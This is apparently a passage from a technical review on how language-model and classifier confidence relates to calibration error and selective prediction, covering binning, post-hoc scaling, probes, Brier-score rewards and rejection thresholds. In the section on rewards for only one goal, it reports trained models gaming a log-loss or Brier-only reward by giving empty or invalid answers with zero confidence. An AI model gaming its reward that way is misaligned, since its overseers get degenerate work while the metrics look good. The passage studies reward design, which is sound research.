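*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* reports ECE for different numbers of bins. For the records-only model, the average ECE rose from 1.1% with five bins to 2.8% with 50. For the X-ray model, it rose only from 9.3% to 10.0%. With more bins, each bin contains fewer predictions, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy add more to the ECE. This matters most for well-calibrated models. The X-ray model's ECE was more than eight times that of the records-only model with five bins, but less than four times as high with 50.

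Replacing ten equal-width bins with bins that held equal numbers of predictions made a much larger difference. After training with extra weight on rare positives, MedFuse's average ECE was 4.9% with equal-width bins and 20.3% with equal-count bins. For acute myocardial infarction, the figures were 9.6% and 30.7%.

The likely reason is that the two calculations grouped predictions by different quantities. Suppose a model gives half its patients a 0.6 probability of having a condition when the true probability is 0.3, and gives the other half 0.4 when the true probability is 0.1. It predicts "present" for the first half and "absent" for the second, with a confidence of 0.6 each time. Its accuracy is 30% on the first half and 90% on the second, which averages to 60%. The model therefore has an ECE of 0 when predictions are grouped by confidence in the predicted class, but an ECE of 0.3 when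 they are grouped by the probability that the condition is present, because every such probability is 0.3 too high.

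## Evidence from text classifiers and language models

Fewer studies measure both calibration and ranking on text than on images. But a language model can produce several different confidence scores for the same answer, which makes it easier to see when a score that does better on one measure does worse on the other.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Label smoothing harms selective prediction on text as well as on images. Xia and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They trained some on ordinary labels of 1 and 0, and others on smoothed labels of 0.7 and 0.3 (α = 0.6, far above the usual 0.1). The label-smoothed networks made fewer errors when they classified every review, but they had a worse AURC and more errors among their most confident predictions.

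Post-hoc methods can do less to repair the damage here because these networks have a single output logit, and the MSP depends only on how far that logit is from zero. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the reviews by confidence. Normalisation, which helped the label-smoothed image networks, requires other logits to compare with the largest. Only a method that treats the two classes differently, for instance by adding an offset to the logit, could reorder the reviews. Xia and colleagues did not measure ECE in this experiment.

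In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, Le Coz and colleagues measured both ECE and AUROC on text classification. They used two sizes each of the pretrained language models RoBERTa and T5, fine-tuned for four tasks. Three have three classes: rating Amazon food reviews, judging the sentiment of sentences in DynaSent, and deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI). The fourth is sorting questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics.

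One approach is to fit every calibration method to a single yes-or-no question, whether the prediction is right. The usual log loss raises the probability of the true class, which lowers the confidence of a wrong prediction only indirectly. This approach instead penalises a wrong prediction with confidence s by −log(1 − s), which lowers s directly. For isotonic regression and histogram binning, it fits one function to all the confidences instead of one per class, so the predicted class cannot change.

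The table gives the results for RoBERTa, averaged over its two sizes. All methods except temperature scaling use the yes-or-no version, and vector scaling also has a penalty that keeps its multipliers close to 1.

| Method | Amazon: ECE | Amazon: AUROC | DynaSent: ECE | DynaSent: AUROC | MNLI: ECE | MNLI: AUROC | Yahoo: ECE | Yahoo: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 0.857 | 16.1% | 0.757 | 9.2% | 0.830 | 19.6% | 0.789 |
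| Temperature scaling | 2.4% | 0.857 | 12.1% | 0.758 | 5.7% | 0.831 | 12.4% | 0.791 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.3% | 0.857 | 1.5% | 0.756 | 0.9% | 0.829 | 1.0% | 0.788 |
| Vector scaling | 1.9% | 0.875 | 6.8% | 0.760 | 1.9% | 0.833 | 2.5% | 0.791 |
| Histogram binning | 0.2% | 0.743 | 0.9% | 0.684 | 0.6% | 0.737 | 0.6% | 0.704 |

Isotonic regression is the clearest example of improving calibration without harming selective prediction. It removed at least 90% of RoBERTa's ECE on every task, and across all 16 combinations of model and task it never changed AUROC by much more than 0.001. Temperature scaling also had little effect on the ranking, changing AUROC by at most 0.006.

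Histogram binning gave the lowest ECE but by far the worst ranking, lowering AUROC in all 16 combinations. The confidences of fine-tuned text models probably cluster near 1, so many inputs fall into the same bin and receive the same confidence. The image results fit this explanation. Histogram binning lowered AUROC by 0.06 to 0.08 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but by less than 0.02 for ImageNet networks, whose confidences are less extreme. Le Coz and colleagues recommend histogram binning for calibration, but temperature scaling or isotonic regression for applications that rank predictions.

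Their figures do not support the claim for which Rabanser and Papernot cite them, that vector and Dirichlet scaling consistently lower AUROC. On text, plain vector scaling raised AUROC in 15 of the 16 combinations and left it unchanged in the other. Dirichlet scaling raised it in 15 and lowered it in one. Even on ImageNet, vector scaling raised AUROC for 16 of the 26 networks. The case against using these two methods for rejection is therefore much weaker than that citation suggests.

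Vector scaling can work well on text because the held-out sample is large. With three classes, it has only six parameters, and Le Coz and colleagues had 78,741 Amazon reviews to fit them on. The larger T5 gained most on that task, where the penalised version of vector scaling raised its AUROC from 0.813 to 0.879. Some of the gain may not come from better ranking, because vector scaling can change the predicted classes, and so change which predictions count as mistakes when AUROC is calculated.

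### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies a softmax. Calibration researchers usually give the model questions with definite answers so they can mark each response right or wrong. They can take a confidence score from several sources.

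**Answer-token probability.** On a four-option multiple-choice question, the score can be the softmax probability of the chosen letter, which is the MSP of a classifier with four classes. A short written answer may have several tokens, and the score is then often their average probability. If the model gives the two tokens of a name probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the average is 0.8, but the probability of writing the whole name is 0.63. Unlike a letter, a correct written answer can also have its probability split between different wordings, such as "Curie" and "Marie Curie".

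A language model can write its confidence as text after its answer, for example "0.85", but nothing in ordinary training makes that number match the share of answers that are right.

One way to measure a language model's confidence in an answer is to run it several times and count how often it gives that answer. Runs may differ because the model can choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. If 12 of 16 runs give the same answer, its confidence is 0.75. This takes 16 times the computation of a single run, and if the model repeats the same mistake in every run, the wrong answer gets a confidence of 1.

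A probe is a small classifier that can learn to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. A second language model can also be trained to read the question and the answer and output the probability that the answer is right.

### Multiple-choice questions and model size

Rabanser and Papernot tested the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. They used the MSP on the first token of the answer as the confidence score.

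On the smaller model, temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the E-AURC unchanged, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both measures. The earlier results for image classifiers followed the same pattern. Some of the ensemble's gain may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from averaging, because a fine-tuned copy can differ from the original model in accuracy and in how it ranks predictions by confidence.

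They also report that the larger model had a lower E-AURC. This is less encouraging than it looks, because E-AURC tends to fall as accuracy rises. An uninformative ranking has an E-AURC of −a ln a, where a is accuracy. Dividing E-AURC by this value gives the normalised AURC that Cattelan and Silva used.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC of a random ranking | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
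| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |

By this measure, the larger model ranked its errors no better than the smaller one. It did make fewer errors, which is consistent with Rabanser and Papernot's explanation that greater capacity reduces approximation error.

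They then split the MMLU questions by how far people and language models agreed on the answers. The smaller model had an E-AURC of 0.018 on the quarter with the most agreement and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. They attribute the difference to Bayes noise, meaning that some questions have no clear answer. But disagreement can also arise when a question has a clear answer but is hard for language models. An E-AURC of 0.316 is close to 0.37, the highest value a random ranking can have at any accuracy, so the MSP was probably of very little use for rejection on those questions.

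### A probe that follows the model's layers

The MSP uses only the model's final output. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, instead built a score from the computation that leads up to it. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes each input through a stack of layers, and part of each layer adds a vector m_ℓ to a running internal state. The partial sums

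s_ℓ = m_1 + … + m_ℓ

trace a path from the first layer to the last.

The researchers describe this path with eleven numbers per layer. One measures how sharply the path turns, 1 − cos(m_{ℓ−1}, m_ℓ). Another measures how straight the path has been so far, and is the length of s_ℓ divided by the total length of the steps. Two steps of equal length give 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Others measure how large each step is and whether it points towards the end of the path.

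A logistic regression then predicts whether the answer is wrong. Its inputs are these numbers and their products with the MSP, so a sharp turn can affect the prediction more when the model is confident. Eusebi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of nine models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on each of five multiple-choice benchmarks. Each benchmark had 10,000 questions, and they held out 20% for testing.

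The probe had a lower AURC than the MSP in 41 of the 45 cases and was at most 0.002 worse in the other four. The table gives five cases. HaluSum is a benchmark about document summaries. The last column gives results for a larger probe that uses the full internal state at every layer.

| Model and benchmark | AURC, MSP | AURC, path probe | AURC, full-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.505 | 0.287 | 0.296 |
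| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluSum | 0.422 | 0.211 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HaluSum | 0.256 | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| DeepSeek-67B, MMLU | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.115 |

The probe never changes the model's answer, so every difference in AURC comes from ranking. For Qwen2.5-72B, the MSP's selective risk rose sharply at low coverage on all five benchmarks because some of the answers with the highest MSP were wrong, and the probe removed this peak.

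It also separated right from wrong answers among predictions with similar MSPs. This is direct evidence of grouping loss, which no rescaling of the MSP could remove. Eusebi and colleagues add that the MSP had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 within most of these confidence ranges. That comparison puts the MSP at a disadvantage, because its values vary little within a narrow range.

The paper has "calibrated" in its title but reports no ECE. It states that the gains grow with the MSP's miscalibration, but the correlation it reports for this, 0.78, is between the gain and the MSP's AURC. AURC does not measure calibration, and the correlation could arise partly because a model with more errors has more room for improvement.

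The probe's output is probably badly calibrated, because training gave right and wrong answers equal total weight. If 10% of the answers are wrong, this weighting multiplies the predicted odds of an error by nine. An answer with a true error probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, then gets a score near 0.5. Applying an increasing function fitted to held-out answers could remove this distortion without changing how the answers are ranked.

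In preliminary tests, Eusebi and colleagues applied the probe to a benchmark it had not trained on, and it beat the MSP only for some combinations of model and benchmark. This is a more serious practical limit, because a developer would need labelled answers from each new task.

### Training with a Brier-score reward

Post-hoc probes leave the language model unchanged, whereas *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to state a useful confidence. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and reporting doubt earns no extra reward.

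Their reward subtracts a Brier score. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = z − (q − z)²

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It cannot gain by giving a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

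Log loss lacks this last property. With log loss, the average reward for an accurately stated confidence p is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65, while the reward for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is 0. Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a guessing game with five options and at most five clues. The model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time, for an accuracy of 0% and an ECE of 0. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, the log-loss model did not fail this way, though it did slightly worse than the Brier model.

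Because the Brier score includes a refinement loss, the model can also earn more by separating likely answers from unlikely ones.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions require facts from two paragraphs, which they mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. The table compares the ordinary reward with the Brier reward on HotpotQA and on six datasets that neither model had trained on. The confidence score is always the percentage the model stated.

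| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Brier | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Brier | ECE, ordinary | ECE, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (expert-written science) | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
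| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Ranking improved on all seven datasets, although the gain on GPQA was no larger than its margin of error. ECE fell on five datasets, stayed the same on GSM8K and more than tripled on CommonsenseQA. Both measures therefore improved on most tasks, as they did in image classifiers trained with flat minima or self-adaptive training.

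The results for the ordinary reward suggest that the apparent conflict on CommonsenseQA is not real. The model trained with that reward has an ECE equal to its error rate on every dataset, as happens when a model states close to 100% confidence in every answer. This also explains its AUROC of 0.5. Its ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA only means that 9% of its answers were wrong, and Damani and colleagues likewise call its apparent calibration there a coincidence.

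The model trained with the Brier reward was underconfident on CommonsenseQA. Its accuracy was 91% and its ECE was 0.30, so its average confidence was probably near 61%, close to its accuracy on HotpotQA. But its confidence scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones much better than the other model's did, so a developer with some labelled questions could recalibrate them without changing that ranking.

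The ordinary model is a weak baseline because it was not trained to state its confidence. The researchers obtained a confidence score by appending a request for a number between 0 and 100 to its finished response. The improvement over this baseline therefore includes the effect of learning to state confidence.

Two other models gave similar results. With OLMo-2-7B, the Brier reward raised AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.51 to 0.58 and lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58 and ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23. Accuracy hardly changed for either model.

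### Several scores for the same answers

Damani and colleagues also took other confidence scores from the model trained with the ordinary reward. Its answers are the same in the first four rows of the following table, so accuracy cannot explain the differences between those rows. The last two columns are averages over the six other datasets.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE |
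|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second 7B model, trained with log loss | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated percentage after Brier reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the answer-token probability was the best at separating correct answers from errors but was almost the worst calibrated. The linear probe had a fairly low ECE but separated them barely better than chance, so a developer who chose between the two by ECE would pick the one that is nearly useless for rejection.

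The probe's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.24. Giving every answer a confidence of 63%, equal to the accuracy, would score 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.233, so the probe was no more informative than that constant. It is a real counterpart of the invented Model A, which was calibrated but whose confidence did not distinguish errors from correct answers.

Damani and colleagues write that the answer-token probability performs poorly because a reasoning model has usually reached its answer before it writes the answer's tokens. Those tokens then get probabilities close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. This explains the high ECE, but the AUROC was 0.72, so the small remaining differences between probabilities still helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

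However, the answer-token probability is an unreliable score. For the same HotpotQA-trained model, its AUROC was 0.79 on MATH-500 and 0.78 on GSM8K, but 0.50 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on SimpleQA, where wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. For a model the researchers trained on mathematics with the ordinary reward, the AUROC was only 0.54 on MATH-500 and 0.48 on GSM8K. Training on a task may make the model's token probabilities uniformly extreme on that task, so that they no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

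The second 7B model did well on familiar questions, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, but lost much of its advantage on other datasets, where its ECE averaged 0.24. Calibration depends heavily on how closely average confidence matches average accuracy, and the accuracy of these models ranged from 12% to 91% across datasets. Even with the Brier reward, the average ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.21. Perez-Lebel and colleagues had also found more uncorrected error on unfamiliar images and question topics.

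### Rewards for only one of the two goals

Damani and colleagues compared their reward with two narrower ones, the first of which used only the Brier score. When they applied this Brier reward to the whole response, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. These answers were always wrong, so the confidence was perfectly calibrated. They then started from the model already trained for accuracy and applied the Brier reward only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence.

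The second alternative trained the model to abstain by scoring a right answer as 1, declining to answer as 0.5 and a wrong answer as 0. For the evaluation, the researchers told this model never to abstain and asked it to state its confidence instead. The table gives the results on HotpotQA.

| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Brier score only, on the confidence | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.08 |
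| Right answers, with credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Right answers minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The Brier-only reward removed most of the ECE but hardly improved the ranking, much like temperature scaling on image classifiers. Its Brier score of 0.24 is again about what a constant confidence near 62% would give, so the model seems to have learnt its average accuracy and little about individual questions. The abstention reward clearly improved AUROC but only slightly improved ECE.

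It is surprising that ranking didn't improve, because a Brier score rewards separation as well as calibration. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model already trained for accuracy was a poor starting point, perhaps because its outputs varied too little for reinforcement learning to find better ones. Matching the average accuracy is also much easier to learn than separating questions the model answers correctly from those it doesn't. Damani and colleagues think learning to answer and learning to state confidence at the same time may help each other, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect because the starting models also differed.

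The reward improved calibration more than the discussion of uncertainty that the model writes before its confidence percentage. Without that discussion, the model trained with the full reward still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. Prompting the ordinary model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Mathematics, and errors that are easy to detect

In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. On three mathematics benchmarks, the Brier reward raised the average AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67 and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. GSM8K, like CommonsenseQA, was an exception. The Brier reward raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.63 but also raised ECE from 0.05 to 0.12. The ordinary model's ECE was already low because its confidence was uniformly high and it was right 91% of the time.

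Both measures improved further when the researchers first trained the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and then applied the Brier reward. AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks reached 0.78 and ECE fell to 0.08. The second 7B model, which judged the ordinary model's answers, did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.10.

On other subjects, the model with the warm-up had the highest average AUROC, 0.66, and the lowest ECE, 0.18. But its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. The researchers found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding one line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, but AUROC fell to 0.62 and ECE rose to 0.21.

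A user would clearly prefer the version with the extra line, although it scores worse on both measures of confidence. Jaeger and colleagues had warned of this weakness in AUROC, since a number given in answer to a history question is probably an easily detected mistake. AURC would have counted the additional errors, but Damani and colleagues do not report it.

### Agreement among samples

Evidence is thinnest for sample agreement, which neither Damani and colleagues nor Eusebi and colleagues tested as a confidence score with both ECE and a ranking measure. Damani and colleagues did combine repeated answers with stated percentages, weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence. If three runs answer "1912" with a confidence of 0.3 each and two answer "1921" with 0.8 each, "1921" wins by 1.6 to 0.9, whereas "1912" would win an ordinary majority vote.

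Averaged over the seven datasets, this weighted vote was more accurate than either a plain majority vote or the most confident answer. Damani and colleagues attribute this to better calibration, but multiplying every confidence by the same number would change calibration without changing any winner. The weighting helps only if right answers get proportionally more confidence than wrong ones, which calibration on average does not guarantee.

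If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model gives to its different answers across repeated runs should add up to no more than 1. After training with the Brier reward, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than with the ordinary reward. A model can therefore give high confidence to two contradictory answers, which a softmax over fixed classes cannot do because its probabilities sum to 1.

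Later work has varied the reward. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares the Brier reward with an entropy-based reward and measures both ECE and AUROC on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

In the experiments that used both measures, the language models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), and their tasks had short answers that a program or another model could mark. Eusebi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters but measured only ranking. Both ECE and selective risk would need a new definition of an error before they could be applied to long answers that are partly right.

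## Rejection rules that need calibrated probabilities

AURC and AUROC depend only on the order of the confidence scores, so neither shows whether a threshold is in the wrong place. A system that compares a predicted probability with a penalty can therefore make decisions that incur large penalties, even if its confidence scores rank every input correctly.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and referring an input to a person costs d. If p is the probability that the prediction is right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should answer when this is no more than the cost of a referral:

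1 − p ≤ d, or p ≥ 1 − d

Under Chow's rule, if an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of d = 0.1, a system should answer only if its prediction is at least 90% likely to be right. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) gives a general version for errors with unequal losses. The system picks the class with the lowest expected loss and answers if that loss is below d. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, a missed case has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss of 0.1. The expected loss is 0.2 for answering "healthy" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for answering "diseased". With d = 0.1, the system should answer "diseased", although "healthy" is more likely.

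Chow's rule requires the true probability, but a classifier provides only its stated confidence. The table below shows 1,000 inputs in three groups, with d = 0.1.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Inputs | Cost of answering all | Cost of referring all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 300 | 45 | 30 |
| 0.85 | 60% | 200 | 80 | 20 |

A system that applies Chow's rule to the stated confidence answers the inputs at 0.95, because 0.95 is above the 0.90 threshold. Each of these answers has an expected cost of 0.15, whereas a referral costs 0.10. The total cost for all three groups is 10 + 45 + 20 = 75, and referring the inputs at 0.95 would reduce it to 60. The stated confidence ranks the groups in order of their true accuracy, so the ranking does not cause the extra cost.

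Calibration error sets an upper bound on this kind of loss. Let C be the true accuracy at score s. The system makes the wrong choice only if 1 − d lies between s and C. The extra loss is then the distance from C to 1 − d, which is at most |s − C|. The average extra loss per input is therefore at most the ECE (computed without bins) for any d. In the example, the extra loss is 0.015 per input and the ECE is 0.085.

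This limit compares the system only with other rules that use the same score. Still, miscalibrated confidences that rank inputs well can lead to worse results than a constant confidence. Suppose d is 0.2 for the earlier classifier, which is right on 90% of an easier half of its inputs and 60% of a harder half. With a constant confidence of 0.75, the system refers everything, and its average loss is 0.20 per input. With confidences of 0.99 and 0.8, it answers everything, and its average loss rises to 0.25. With calibrated confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, it answers the easier half and refers the harder half, which reduces the average loss to 0.15.

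*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* describes well-calibrated confidence as a core requirement for selective prediction. This is true if a system applies Chow's rule to its stated confidence, but not if its developer fits the threshold to labelled data.

### Thresholds fitted on held-out data

With labelled held-out examples, a developer can compute the cost of each threshold and choose the one with the lowest cost. In the table, the cost is 60 for answering only the inputs at 0.99, 75 for answering the top two groups, 135 for answering everything, and 100 for referring everything. The developer would therefore put the threshold between 0.95 and 0.99, and the system would make the same decisions as a calibrated one.

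A fitted threshold is right only for the cost it was fitted to. If d rises to 0.2, the inputs with a score of 0.95 become worth answering, and the developer has to fit the threshold again. With calibrated confidences of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.60, the system only needs to compare them with 0.8 instead of 0.9. This helps when the cost of a referral varies between inputs, such as when specialists are harder to reach at night. Finding the best threshold for every d would require knowing the accuracy at every score, which amounts to calibrating the score.

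Costs can also be hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), instead starts from a limit r* on selective risk:

1. Sort m held-out examples by confidence and start with a threshold in the middle.
2. Compute an upper bound b on the selective risk at this threshold.
3. If b is below r*, lower the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise raise it.
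4. Repeat the second and third steps, halving the range each time, for a total of L = ⌈log₂ m⌉ thresholds.

If k of the n accepted examples are errors, b is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{k} (n choose j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ/L

The bound b is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be only δ/L. Geifman and El-Yaniv prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk is within its bound at every threshold the search tries. This holds for any confidence score, calibrated or not. A score that ranks predictions poorly reduces coverage, and the search may find no threshold that meets r*.

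In all the experiments, the error rate on separate test images stayed below the chosen limit. A ResNet-50 classified 49% of ImageNet test images under a limit of 5%, and 65% under a limit of 10%.

However, the bounds they report are tighter than those the formula gives. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with a 1% error limit, the classifier accepted about 3,911 held-out images and misclassified about 31 of them. They report a bound of 0.99% at δ = 0.001, but the formula gives about 1.5%. If the true error rate were 0.99%, the chance of seeing 31 or fewer errors would be 12%.

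The proof also wrongly treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search chooses thresholds after seeing the errors at earlier ones. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two safer options. A developer can fix a grid of thresholds beforehand and divide δ by the size of the whole grid, or choose the threshold on one sample and compute its bound on another. The second option doesn't require dividing δ, so 31 errors in 3,911 would give a bound of about 1.3%.

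Meeting a limit on selective risk is also different from minimising cost. In the table, the top two groups together have an error rate of 55/800, or 6.9%. Under a 7% limit, the system could answer both groups, even though referring the inputs at 0.95 would have a lower cost.

If the user fixes coverage instead, the held-out examples need no labels, but sampling error remains. Rabanser and Papernot estimate that coverage typically deviates from a target c by about √(c(1 − c)/m), where m is the number of held-out examples. For a target of 80% and 1,000 examples, that is 1.3 percentage points.

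### When the data shift

All these methods assume future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. Suppose a new hospital sends 200 inputs with confidence 0.99, 600 with 0.95 and 200 with 0.85, and accuracy at each confidence is unchanged. The error rate of a threshold that accepts the top two groups rises from 6.9% to 94/800, or about 12%. Chow's rule with calibrated confidences still makes the choice with the lowest expected loss for every input, because it depends only on the accuracy at each confidence.

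That advantage disappears if the accuracy at a given confidence changes. This can happen under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. If the inputs with a confidence of 0.99 include both sharp and blurred images, and the classifier is worse on the blurred ones, a hospital with more blurred images will have lower accuracy at that confidence. A calibrated score can fail in this way because of grouping loss, whereas the true probability of being right given the whole input would remain valid.

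Rabanser and Papernot tested how distribution shifts affect selective prediction. They used CIFAR-10C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. For each level, they pooled the kinds of corruption and plotted accuracy against coverage. They also used Camelyon17, which contains image patches of lymph nodes that may show cancer, with test patches from a different hospital system than the training data. Stronger shifts moved the accuracy-coverage curve further below the curve for a perfect ordering. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a system needs a more robust ranking or a way to detect shifts.

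These curves don't show how much of the change comes from ranking, because the gap to a perfect ordering, like the E-AURC, tends to grow when accuracy falls. The curves also use a new threshold for each coverage on the shifted data, whereas a deployed system would keep its old one. They therefore leave out errors caused by keeping a threshold that no longer fits.

One way to correct a threshold is to weight each held-out example by how much more common such inputs are in the new data. In the hospital example, the weights are 200/500 = 0.4 for inputs at 0.99 and 600/300 = 2 for inputs at 0.95. The weighted error rate is then

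(0.4 × 10 + 2 × 45) / (0.4 × 500 + 2 × 300) = 94/800

which is the correct rate at the new hospital. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) builds such weights into a method with a guarantee on selective risk. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that large weights make the risk estimate noisier, that capping them usually introduces bias, and that errors in the weights require a separate analysis.

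Thresholds can be much harder to certify when the weights must be estimated. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study systems that must answer at least a minimum share of shifted inputs while keeping selective risk below a limit. Their procedure either certifies a threshold that meets both conditions or refuses to give one. In 1,024 synthetic settings, it certified a threshold in 583 with the exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. They found no false certificates. A simpler "plug-in" threshold without a guarantee broke the conditions by a statistically significant margin in 662 settings. The procedure also refused to certify a question-answering system that moved from SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) to NewsQA (questions about news stories).

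Detecting a shift can be easier than correcting for it, because detection needs no labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) computes a bound on coverage for familiar data and treats a violation as a sign of shift. If a threshold that accepted 80% of held-out inputs accepts only 60% of new ones, the inputs have changed. This check could miss a shift that lowers the network's accuracy but not its confidence.

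### Rejecting inputs whose confidence is unreliable

A system can also use rejection to improve the calibration of the answers it gives. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) call a classifier selectively calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on the inputs it accepts. Their rejector g looks for the lowest calibration error on accepted inputs, subject to a minimum coverage ξ:

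minimise calibration error given g(X) = 1, subject to E[g(X)] ≥ ξ

Lung cancer is the motivating example. If a patient has a 30% risk of developing it, the prediction "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor may need to know that the risk is 30%. An ordinary rejector is more likely to accept predictions for patients with clear outcomes, for whom the prediction is least useful.

Rejecting for calibration can have the opposite effect to rejecting for accuracy. Suppose half the inputs are easy, with a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 99%, and the other half are hard, with a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 60%. At 50% coverage, an ordinary rejector keeps the easy inputs, which gives a selective risk of 1% but a calibration error of 0.19. A rejector that minimises calibration error keeps the hard inputs, for a calibration error of 0 but a selective risk of 40%.

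In this example, recalibration can change 0.8 to 0.99, so there is no need to choose between accuracy and calibration on the easy inputs. The case for rejection is stronger when inputs with different faults share a score, because a function of the score alone can't separate them.

But a rejector that can recognise those inputs must use extra information, and a recalibrator could use the same information to correct the classifier's confidence on them. Rejection makes more sense when the system can detect that an input is unusual but not whether the confidence is too high or too low.

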